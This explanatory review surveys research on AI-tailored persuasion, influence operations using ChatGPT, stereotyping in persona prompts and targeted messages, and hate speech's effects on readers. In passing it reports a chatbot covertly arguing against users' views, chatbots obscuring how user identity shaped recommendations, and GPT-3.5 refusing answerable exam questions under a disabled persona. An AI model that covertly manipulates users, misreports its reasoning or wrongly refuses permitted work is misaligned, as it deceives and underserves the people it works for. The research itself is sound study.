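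The second result combines human and AI posts. Both studies used the same AI posts, but the human posts came from new writers, who wrote for their own demographic group. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and rated posts tailored to the wrong group lower (4.55).

### Why do the results differ?

Results vary partly because models receive different kinds of information about people. A model may be able to infer what someone would enjoy on holiday from their personality, but it can learn little about their views on sanctions from their age and gender. A model can also misjudge a group. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which none of nine models accurately reproduced the range of political opinions in 22 American demographic groups. They suspect that some of their tailored messages put people off by treating them as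 typical members of a group.

The effect of tailoring also depends on the topic. The advert for Rome could offer nightlife to an extravert and a weekend without plans to someone disorganised, but an advert for sneakers has less that can be varied. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no message increased it much.

Salvi and colleagues found a large gain from personal data in debates, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one in conversations, so a conversational format does not fully explain the large gain. People reveal what they think in any conversation, and a model can respond to that even if it has no personal data about them beforehand. This may reduce the advantage of having the data.

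The studies also differ in how obvious the tailoring is. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention what it knew about the reader. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used an AI assistant that referred openly to each person's background, because attempts at personalisation had failed in earlier studies. Open references might make a message feel more relevant, or make the reader feel watched.

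Researchers also use different comparisons and measures. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* compared real Facebook adverts that matched people's personalities more or less closely, and people found the closer matches more persuasive. People's ratings can also change without their behaviour changing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

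Chance probably explains some of the rest. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so when it finds a significant one, the estimate tends to be too high. The estimate of 0.43 points deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest sample and is compatible with the null result for GPT-4. But it applies only to political opinions in Britain and to models available by May 2025, and newer models may be better at using personal data.

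### A million readers

Suppose a campaign gets a million people to talk with a persuasive chatbot, and personalisation adds 0.43 points on the opinion scale. If each point means one more supporter per hundred people, personalisation would bring in 4,300 extra supporters (95% interval 2,200 to 6,400).

If only one person in ten has the conversation, the gain falls to 430 extra supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the gain from personalisation fades at the same rate, about 170 of those supporters would be left.

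The assumption about supporters is the weakest. The researchers measured how strongly people agreed with a statement. Many people can agree slightly more without anybody changing sides, but a modest average shift can also move many undecided people into support.

Under the same assumptions, a chatbot with no personal data and a simple instruction to be persuasive would win over about 83,400 of the million, so most of the persuasion doesn't depend on personal data. But 4,300 votes could decide a close local election, and tailoring costs very little once a campaign has the data.

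Getting people to have the conversation is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the trial, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

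The hidden persuasion often had no chance to work because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The researchers had chosen an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, so hidden persuasion may be even less effective on a subject like abortion.

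### Campaigns aimed at minority groups

The best-known online campaign aimed at a minority predates modern language models. In 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts on American social networks, posed as Black activists on pages such as "Blacktivist". The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that the agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group. Many of the posts were about police violence and Black pride, but shortly before the presidential election, some urged Black voters to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate.

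The fall in Black turnout that year doesn't by itself show that the posts had any effect, because Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. The campaign does show what a hostile sender might want from fine-grained control. Its staff had to imitate the voice of a community they didn't belong to, in a foreign language, for months. A modern model could do much of this writing, but the sender would still need to find followers.

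Documented cases that involve generated text are less clear. In 2024, Meta removed a network of fake accounts that it traced to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. Some of the accounts posed as African Americans or Jewish students and posted comments about the war in Gaza, which Meta thought AI had probably written. Posing as members of a minority group is different from targeting them, and Meta described the intended audience as people in the United States and Canada. Meta also said it had caught the network before real communities engaged with it.

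A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also used a minority as cover, running a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Neither this operation nor an Iranian one exposed at the same time was reported to target a minority group.

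None of these cases involved a minority language, as far as the public accounts show. Campaigns in minority languages may be rare, or companies may be worse at noticing them. The trials are also least informative about language, because Hackenburg and Margetts recruited only people whose first language was English, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers. An English message may have no effect on someone who reads little English, so translating it could help far more than adjusting the argument to the reader's age or job.

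### How much text, and how many readers?

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* shows in unusual detail how propagandists use a chatbot. It also shows why the amount they write is a poor measure of their influence.

The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to offer articles to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. These were easier to produce in bulk than the articles but apparently reached fewer people, attracting few likes, views or replies.

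The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge documents made to look leaked and to write scripts for audio clips. Some of the claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. This shows that the claims reached people, but not that anyone believed them. Much of the fake centre's published research seems to have been the honest work of local staff who didn't know who employed them.

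*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first time it had reported a campaign it considered high-impact. The rating deserves some caution, because OpenAI can see what its users write far better than how readers respond. The operators may be no better informed. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the Russian operators also used ChatGPT to report to their superiors, and people who write such reports have a reason to exaggerate their success.

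Many warnings about AI propaganda rely only on evidence of what models can produce. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review, describes an experiment in which publicly available models rapidly wrote 102 blog articles of tailored health disinformation, which shows that such articles are easy to produce. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

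### Has anyone tested hostile messages on minority readers?

None of the trials described here tested messages targeted at a minority group. Hackenburg and Margetts came closest, because GPT-4 was sometimes given a reader's ethnicity. Using it made messages no more persuasive than using any other fact about the reader. But the messages were ordinary political arguments, and the main results compare readers by age, gender, education, religion and politics, not by ethnic group. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personalised messages supporting transgender rights, but those messages are about a minority rather than targeted at one.

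There is good reason for the gap, since sending real voters messages designed to keep them at home could cause the harm the study was meant to measure. Researchers could more safely invent an election inside the experiment, with small cash prizes at stake, and test whether tailored messages discourage people from taking part. They would have to explain the deception to all participants afterwards.

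Without such a trial, the results on political opinions are only a rough guide. Discouraging people from voting might be easier than changing their views, because a message only has to make staying at home seem reasonable. On the other hand, members of a group may quickly spot an outsider imitating them, and the charity trial suggests that a bad match is worse than no tailoring. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. A threatening message that names someone's street and place of worship could frighten them badly without persuading anybody.

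### Health advice, charity and replies to hate

Tailoring also has good uses, and the same evidence applies to them. A health service might encourage exercise by telling some people what they could achieve and others what illnesses they could avoid. When Matz and colleagues tried this, people slightly favoured the message that matched their outlook, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier work in which model-written public messages were more persuasive than those from government agencies. A health service may therefore gain more by using a model to write one clear message than by writing a different one for each kind of patient.

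The charity trial supports this. In the second study, posts by GPT-4.5 received 13.3% of the bonus on average, compared with 10.5% for posts by ordinary people, who were competing for a $10 prize. A small charity with no professional writers could benefit from that difference without collecting personal data or risking a wrong guess about a donor's religion or politics.

Some messages are more persuasive because they respond to what a person has said. Caffier and colleagues describe an experiment in which personalised conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, an effect that lasted for two months. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) applies a similar idea to counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts instead of removing them. It argues that a reply addressing the particular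 claim in a post can be more persuasive than a standard one.

For many minority readers, though, tailoring may be most valuable for making information easier to understand and act on, rather than more persuasive. A clinic could use a model to translate its vaccination leaflet into a language local families read easily, explain which documents they need and list the nearest bus stop. The trials don't measure this benefit, because their participants could already read the generic message. The clinic would still need a fluent speaker to check the leaflet, since a mistake about a dose or an appointment could do more harm than a dull message.

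## Does writing for or as a group amplify stereotypes?

Language models often produce stereotypes when told to write for a group or as a member of one. The evidence is clearest for persona prompts, because researchers have compared the output with what the same model writes without a persona and with text by real members of the group. There is also good evidence that models write differently for men and for women, but not that more detailed requests widen the difference. Most of the stereotypes in these studies are flattering or bland, so a toxicity filter would miss them.

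### One model, three control codes

In an early test, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) had language models finish the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. One of the models was CTRL, which imitates the source specified by its control code. It finished the openings three times, using a different code each time: one for Wikipedia, one for a Reddit forum where people debate opinions, and one for a Reddit forum where they post passing thoughts. Because the openings stayed the same, any difference between the three sets of text comes from the code or from chance.

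The researchers measured regard, which is how favourably a text presents the person or group it is about. Regard differs from sentiment, the overall mood of a text. "The whole town mourned her" is sad but shows high regard for the woman. The table gives the share of texts that a classifier labelled as showing negative regard.

| Text | African Americans | European Americans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
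| Wikipedia's own sentences | 13.8% | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 25.0% | 25.1% | −0.1 |
| CTRL, Thought code | 32.0% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| CTRL, Opinion code | 34.1% | 33.2% | 0.9 |

Switching CTRL from the Wikipedia code to the Opinion code made its text much more negative about both groups, by 9.1 points for African Americans and 8.1 for European Americans. The gap between them grew by only one point, a change that chance could easily produce even if all 7,657 openings about race had concerned these two groups. These results show no clear sign that the code amplified a racial stereotype.

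The results for gender are less clear. In texts about film actors, the share showing positive regard fell from 35.9% to 26.5% for men and from 29.3% to 16.2% for women, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.3 percentage points. This may be amplification, but it could also be due to chance.

Texts about occupations moved the other way. Dhamala and colleagues counted how many used male or female language. Across four fields of work, the same model averaged 2.94 male texts for every female one with the Wikipedia code and 1.85 with the Opinion code, compared with 2.29 in Wikipedia's own sentences.

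The Opinion code's effect on stereotypes about work also differed between fields, which the average does not show. In science and technology, it weakened the stereotype, as the ratio fell from about eight male texts per female text to fewer than five. In healthcare, where female texts were already in the majority, it seems to have strengthened the stereotype, as their lead grew from about two to one to more than three to one. However, the healthcare figures rest on fewer than 100 gendered texts for each code.

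The regard scores need some caution because Dhamala and colleagues checked their sentiment, toxicity and gender measures against human judgments, but not their regard measure. A control code also can't specify who will read the text, though a modern prompt can.

### Energy messages for men and women

Tunazzina Islam's *Who Gets Which Message?* audited GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large by having them write messages of about 50 words urging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. In the minimal condition, the request gave only the position to argue for and the reader's gender and age group. With two positions, two genders and four age groups, this produced 16 messages per model, or 48 in all. The richer condition added one of five American regions and a theme such as patriotism, the economy or human health, and produced 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in all.

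#### Odds ratios

The audit uses odds ratios to find words that are typical of messages for one group. In its worked example, the word "driven" accounts for 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of the 600 in messages for women. The formula divides the odds for men by the odds for women. It first adds 1 to the number of adjectives that are "driven" and to the number that aren't, so that a word missing from one side doesn't lead to division by zero:

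odds ratio = (26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591) ≈ 2.93

The audit gives the answer as 2.47, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A word is more typical of messages for men if its ratio is above 1, and of messages for women if it is below 1.

In the minimal condition, the audit applied this formula to whole categories of words. Words about assertiveness and independence were more typical of messages for men, with ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Words about home and family were more typical of messages for women, with ratios of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.43. Both results fit familiar stereotypes, but each model wrote only eight short messages for each gender. With so little text, the ratios are unstable, because the first appearance of a category roughly doubles its odds. Words about ability, for example, were more typical of messages for women in GPT-4o (0.33) but of messages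 for men in Llama (2.66).

The ratios for age are unusable because they show warm words as over-represented in all four age groups and cold words as under-represented in all four. That can't happen when the formula compares each group with the other three.

In the richer condition, which provides much more text, GPT-4o's most typical nouns for men included "trailblazer", "adventure" and "innovator", and those for women included "comfort", "tradition" and "home". Llama's list for men contained "guy", "dude" and "brother", and its list for women contained "girl", "lady" and "sister". The audit's word lists count "guy" as masculine language and "lady" as feminine, so part of the measured difference is only in how the messages address their readers, which is hardly a stereotype. Another test, which checks whether the men's words are closer in meaning to words about careers and power, has the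 same weakness because "man" and "woman" are among the words it compares.

#### The Persuasion Bias Index

To measure how forcefully a message speaks to its reader, the audit introduces the Persuasion Bias Index, which has three parts:

agency = (H − L) ÷ (H + L)

certainty = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

commands = 0.1 × the number of commands

H is the number of high-agency verbs, which present someone as in control, and L is the number of low-agency verbs, which present someone as passive. C is the number of words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and D is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps". The index is the sum of the three parts. For example, a message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, one word of certainty, one hedge and two commands scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

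| Model | Certainty, for women | Certainty, for men | Index, for women | Index, for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models used more certain language for men, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The overall index differed significantly between men and women only for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o also used more high-agency verbs for men, but the other two models showed no clear difference in agency. Mistral gave women slightly more commands than men, so the models were not more forceful with men in every way.

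The index scores some words oddly. It counts "can" as a hedge, so "Together, we can power our homes" scores as hesitant, although most readers would find it encouraging. The message containing that sentence has an index of −1.80, among the lowest in the audit's examples. Those examples also highlight the nouns "waves" and "storms" as words that count towards the score.

The printed figures are also slightly inconsistent. For Llama, the averages of the three parts add up to 0.55 for women and 0.53 for men, which would reverse the small difference in the index. The agency average may leave out messages that contain no relevant verbs, which would explain the mismatch. The result for certainty is more trustworthy because it appears in all three models and doesn't depend on how the parts are combined.

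Other measures of style gave mixed results. Llama wrote significantly more formally to women than to men, while the other two models showed no significant difference. On themes such as future generations, messages for women more often expressed caring or sadness, and GPT-4o's messages for men more often expressed approval.

### Did more detail widen the gap?

The audit concludes that adding a theme and a region amplifies the differences between groups. But it didn't analyse style or persuasion in the minimal condition, because 16 messages per model were too few. That leaves no baseline for the certainty gap it found with a theme and region added. The vocabulary results can't be compared either, because the audit reports categories of words in one condition and individual words in the other.

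The conclusion may still be right, because context gives a model more opportunities to use a stereotype. A message about patriotism, for example, invites different assumptions about a young woman and an old man than a message on no particular topic. A researcher could easily test this by generating several hundred messages per model from the minimal request and scoring them in the same way.

A firmer conclusion is possible if the baseline is a model that doesn't know its reader's gender. Such a model can't write differently for men and women, so its gap is zero apart from chance. When the request named a gender, messages for men were more certain than messages for women by 0.12 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary requests for targeted messages thus produced a difference that nobody had asked for. The audit includes no messages written by people, so it is unknown whether human campaign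 writers do the same. It also didn't test the messages on readers. Since tailoring adds little persuasion on average, the more certain tone may not persuade any more men.

### Writing as a member of a group

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as, for example, an Asian woman or a White man. They collected 2,700 descriptions covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender.

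"Marked" is a term from linguistics. People are more likely to say "a Black lawyer" than "a White lawyer" because they treat White as the default and mark departures from it. The researchers took White people and men as the defaults and looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of other groups.

Descriptions of White people were distinguished by plain physical words such as "blue", "blonde" and "fair". Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". Descriptions of Middle Eastern people focused on religion and traditional dress. None of the top words is negative in itself. The stereotype comes from repeatedly describing women from the same group as delicate or resilient.

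The prompt gave the models a reason to mention ethnicity, so some of this was bound to happen. The researchers therefore compared the models' descriptions with people's. In an earlier study, White and Black Americans had answered the same kind of prompt by describing themselves, either as they were or as if they were the other race. The models' descriptions contained more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people's did. However, people used a wider range of stereotypes, while the models used only those that sound positive.

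Word lists are a crude way to measure this. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes for White characters than for Black ones, because it described White men as tall and athletic too. Cheng and colleagues therefore also searched for distinctive words without a list. They found similar patterns in short stories, a more ordinary use of a chatbot. Martial arts distinguished stories about Asian characters, while determination and hard work distinguished stories about women of colour. Only neutral words, such as "town" and "shop", distinguished stories about the default groups.

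#### Exam questions in character

A self-description has to draw on identity, but the right answer to an exam question is the same whoever gives it. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models questions from 24 collections covering subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and history. The models answered under 19 personas, including "a physically-disabled person", "a religious person" and "a woman".

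GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. Of its errors as a disabled person, 58% were refusals to answer, often on the grounds that a disabled person couldn't do the calculation. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered that it doesn't. The model also scored 69% lower on college chemistry when answering as a religious person than as "a human".

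This is the cleanest evidence that a persona can amplify a stereotype, because the "human" persona scored about the same as no persona, so the losses came from the group label. But playing a man, a woman or a White person caused no significant overall loss. One version of GPT-3.5 did worse on at least one set of questions with 80% of the personas, compared with 42% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The wording of the instructions probably contributed. One of the three versions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess what those abilities are. In the comparison they report, Gupta and colleagues found a 40% loss for the disabled persona averaged over all three wordings, but a 53% loss with one of them. Adding an instruction not to make stereotypical assumptions did little or nothing. Making the persona a disabled lawyer for law questions or a disabled historian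 for history questions helped much more, but this works only if the developer knows the subject in advance. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

#### Imitating a group from outside

Companies and researchers sometimes use language models with assigned personas in place of human survey participants. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether the models' answers resemble those of real group members. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They then checked which set of answers the models' text was closer to.

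The question of what it is like to belong to a group in America gave 24 comparisons for each identity, one for each combination of four models and six measures of similarity. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, so the problem isn't confined to minorities. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view of immigration, it wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A blind person giving an opinion on immigration would have little reason to mention this, though a sighted person imagining blindness might.

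Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn how outsiders talk about a group, because text on the internet rarely states who its author is, and the words "a blind person" may well have been written by someone sighted. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. All four models gave less varied answers than real group members did, and making their word choice more random produced gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's.

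The problem depended on the task, and it almost disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive, because the personas made little difference there. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though not all the way. Developers who want varied test users may not need to mention ethnicity or gender, because personas built from hobbies, pets and favourite meals gave at least as wide a range of answers on most of the models.

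### What does a name bring with it?

Names can carry stereotypes. Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead examined Jewish names in *From Myth to Model* (*American Psychologist*, 2026). According to the Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, GPT-4 Turbo produced 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans and wrote a 100-word biography for each. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then had 378 people and two language models rate the characters.

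The characters who originally had Jewish names came across as more intelligent, confident, assertive, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likable. In an example from Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), Zachary Oppenheimer is a sharp, ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal sacrifices behind his success, while Curtis Stewart makes history vivid and gives others important support. Many of the traits are admirable individually, but the combination of power and coldness resembles an old antisemitic stereotype. When the researchers asked the models for famous characters with the same profile, they suggested Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, and Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*.

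Removing the names was a good precaution because it kept the raters from adding their own prejudices about Jewish people. The same pattern appeared with models from DeepSeek and Mistral. But the original prompt may have encouraged it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, the prompt asked the model to imagine itself as a novelist good at matching names to character traits, which comes close to asking for the name to mean something. The reports mention no biographies by human novelists, so the study shows a stereotyped difference but not that the model's biographies are more stereotyped than what people write.

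The way a prompt conveys identity can change the result. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six kinds of cue, such as using a name or stating the attribute outright, on seven models and four writing and advice tasks. Results were mostly similar across cues, but they differed enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently. The researchers therefore warn against broad claims based on a single cue. The warning applies to the energy audit and the exam study, which used only explicit labels, and to the study of Jewish names.

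### Have newer models stopped stereotyping?

Models in 2026 still use stereotypes to fill in missing information about people, though they also make things up for other reasons. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested what 12 recent models inferred about 150 invented users. Fifty fitted common stereotypes, 50 defied them and 50 were neutral. A judging model looked for inferences that went beyond the evidence and sorted them into stereotypes and plain fabrications.

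| Invented users | Stereotyped inferences | Fabricated inferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit stereotypes | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defy stereotypes | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models over-inferred more about users who fitted stereotypes than about users who defied them, with gaps of 4.0 to 10.5 points. But fabrication was far more common than stereotyping, and neutral users fared almost as badly as stereotypical ones, so fabrication would remain a serious problem even if the models stopped stereotyping.

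Stereotypes can also make generated text harder to control. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) discusses earlier research in which models received a persona combining a group with a particular opinion, and sometimes replaced that opinion with one that people associate with the group. A novelist who asks for a devout grandmother with radical politics might therefore get one with conventional politics.

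Some stereotyped text appears even when the prompt specifies no persona or intended reader. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that when they typed "I'm alone with an African" into Google, the AI summary above the search results advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. These were informal searches, and the words "I'm alone with" may suggest fear by themselves. Still, a researcher who had added a persona to the same query might have blamed the persona for a stereotype that appears without it.

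### When is it courtesy to adapt to a reader?

People adjust how they speak to suit their listeners, and a model that wrote to a child the way it writes to a tax lawyer would be less useful and no fairer. All three models in the energy audit wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24, and few of those readers would mind.

Adapting text to a reader is easiest to defend when it responds to something they have said or are likely to need. It becomes stereotyping when the model infers a person's character, tastes or abilities from their group. In the audit, one of Mistral's messages told men over 65 that clean energy would save them cash for fishing trips, and another told older women that their grandchildren would thank them. If one older man in four goes fishing, the first message suits him but shows the other three that the sender was guessing. A sentence explaining how a pension affects eligibility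 for a solar grant would also be based on age, but it would tell pensioners something useful.

Tailoring text to a group is also riskier when it changes the substance as well as the style. A bank can explain the same loan in simpler words without changing the offer. But if a careers chatbot suggests less ambitious jobs to women, they learn less about their options. This can harm them, and it's hard for them to notice because they can't see what the chatbot suggested to men, whereas a misjudged tone is only annoying.

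Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked several popular chatbots for recommendations while revealing that the user belonged to one of four American racial groups. The recommendations followed racial stereotypes whether the user stated their identity outright or only gave indirect clues. When the researchers asked about the influence of the user's identity, the chatbots' answers obscured it.

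Whether users state their identity or only reveal it matters for consent. Someone who mentions being Black while asking for a hairdresser probably wants the chatbot to use that information, but someone whose choice of words merely suggests it while they ask for a film may not. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when identity has shaped a recommendation. The stereotype would remain, but the user could reject it and ask again.

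Refusing to adapt text can also favor one group. If a model's default reader is a White man, as the idea of markedness suggests, a message meant for everyone may be written for him. A leaflet that describes sunburn only as red skin is less helpful to people with dark skin, on whom redness is harder to see. Adding a line about how sunburn feels would help them without assuming anything about their personality or way of life.

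### What do group members prefer?

Many members of minority groups seem to prefer a chatbot that doesn't imitate the way their group speaks, at least in writing. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not Like Us, Hunty* with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept a chatbot's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Everyone used one chatbot that wrote in standard American English and one that wrote in African American English or queer slang, to match their group.

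Both groups relied more on the standard chatbot than on the one that sounded like them, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard chatbot more and preferred it overall. Queer slang speakers had no clear preference. They found the slang chatbot more frustrating, but felt more as if somebody was there when they used it.

The task was to find facts, and people may want plain language for that but not for casual conversation. Participants might also dislike a caricature of their speech without objecting to an accurate imitation. Basoah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models have trouble writing African American English. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 the persona of a Black woman, it began most of its answers with "Oh, girl".

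*Finding A Voice* (2025) supports this interpretation. African American English did badly in text chatbots, but African American users favoured spoken chatbots that had an African American voice and only subtle features of the dialect. The medium and the amount of dialect both seem to matter, so developers can't assume that users will prefer more imitation. Group averages are also a poor guide to what any one person wants. A chatbot could start in standard English and change its style when a user asks, so that it doesn't have to guess how someone speaks from who they appear to be.

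## What do hateful and stereotyped texts do to the people who read them?

Hate speech can distress the people it attacks and make other readers more prejudiced, although almost all the evidence concerns text that people wrote. Generated text has shifted opinions and strengthened stereotypes in several experiments. The researchers measured those changes during the session or straight after it, so it is unclear how long they last or whether people act on them. Most other studies of generated text score the text without showing it to anyone it might affect.

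### The people under attack

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of hateful material online, in traditional media and in political propaganda. The studies date from 1996 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Unlike the experiments, the surveys compare people who happen to have seen different amounts of this material and may also differ in other ways. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

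| Outcome | Evidence | Difference | 95% interval | People (studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | Experiments | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 187 (2) |
| Symptoms of depression | Surveys | 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.53 | 1,933 (5) |
| Satisfaction with life | Surveys | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 1,809 (3) |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 248 (2) |
| Negative attitudes to the group attacked | Experiments | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 1,803 (8) |
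| Support for political violence | Experiments | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 | 373 (2) |
| Violent behaviour | Surveys | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 7,602 (2) |

The experiments and the surveys produced very different results for depression. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person who saw hate speech in the experiments had more symptoms than about 87% of those who didn't. In the surveys, the figure is about 61%. The experimental estimate comes from only 187 people, so it may well be too high. It may also reflect a passing low mood more than an illness.

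The surveys are closer to everyday life, but they can't show whether exposure to hate speech or depression came first. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2019), in *On the Link between Exposure to Hate Speech and Depression*, surveyed 3,827 gay and lesbian people. Those who encountered a lot of hate speech had more severe symptoms of depression and more suicidal thoughts than those who encountered little. Hate speech may have caused this, but someone with hostile family and colleagues might hear more of it and also be depressed for other reasons.

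Only 10 of the 55 studies in the review clearly tested members of a minority, so its averages are only a rough guide to what the targets of hate speech feel. The experiments make it likely that hate speech can hurt people quickly, but the evidence for lasting harm comes mainly from surveys.

### Bystanders

People who often see hate speech may stop being upset by it and come to think less of its victims. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) tested this idea in Poland with one experiment and surveys of 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents. In the experiment, 39 students read hateful comments from an online forum and 36 read harmless ones. All then rated how willing they were to have members of various minorities as neighbours, colleagues or relatives. Those who had read the hateful comments were less sensitive to hate speech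 and less accepting of the groups it attacked.

According to The Journalist's Resource, frequent exposure to hate speech in the adult survey was associated with *less* prejudice once the researchers accounted for people's lower sensitivity, and they couldn't explain why. Perhaps some people see a lot of hate speech because they follow minority issues sympathetically.

Madriaza and colleagues report that, in the students' experiment, hate speech reduced the intention to discriminate by 0.47 standard deviations. This contradicts the original paper, so they probably read the acceptance scale backwards. The result is weak in either direction, because one end of its 95% interval is only 0.01 from zero.

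Other experiments mostly support a harmful effect on attitudes, but their results vary so much that a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.05 to 1.88 standard deviations. Exposure didn't clearly increase support for political violence, though only two experiments tested this.

Hate speech might also spread prejudice by making it seem normal. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed 1,060 Polish adults about their news sources and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent users of social media were more prejudiced against Muslims than people who relied on traditional media, and they saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal. But *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society* reports an experiment in which readers saw no, few or many hateful comments, and the comments didn't change what readers thought the public believed.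 A single session may be too short to alter someone's sense of what is normal. The survey result may also have another cause, since the survey measured where people got their news, not how much hate speech they read.

### Stereotyped descriptions

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how generated stereotypes affect readers. Participants chose traits that fitted their first impressions of 12 men and 12 women in photographs, and tended to pick traits that other people associate with the person's gender. They then judged 24 new faces with the help of short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Participants believed that an AI had analysed the faces, but the researchers had given the model three traits for each description and had themselves matched the descriptions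 to the faces.

In an experiment with 192 people, stereotyped descriptions amplified readers' stereotypes by widening the gap between the traits they chose for men and for women beyond its starting point. Descriptions that defied the stereotypes reversed the gap, and neutral ones removed it. Readers' choices reflected 51% of the bias in the stereotyped descriptions and 45% of the bias in the opposite ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 196 people read descriptions in which GPT-3.5 could word the traits more freely. The stereotyped descriptions again amplified the stereotypes, but the neutral ones didn't remove them.

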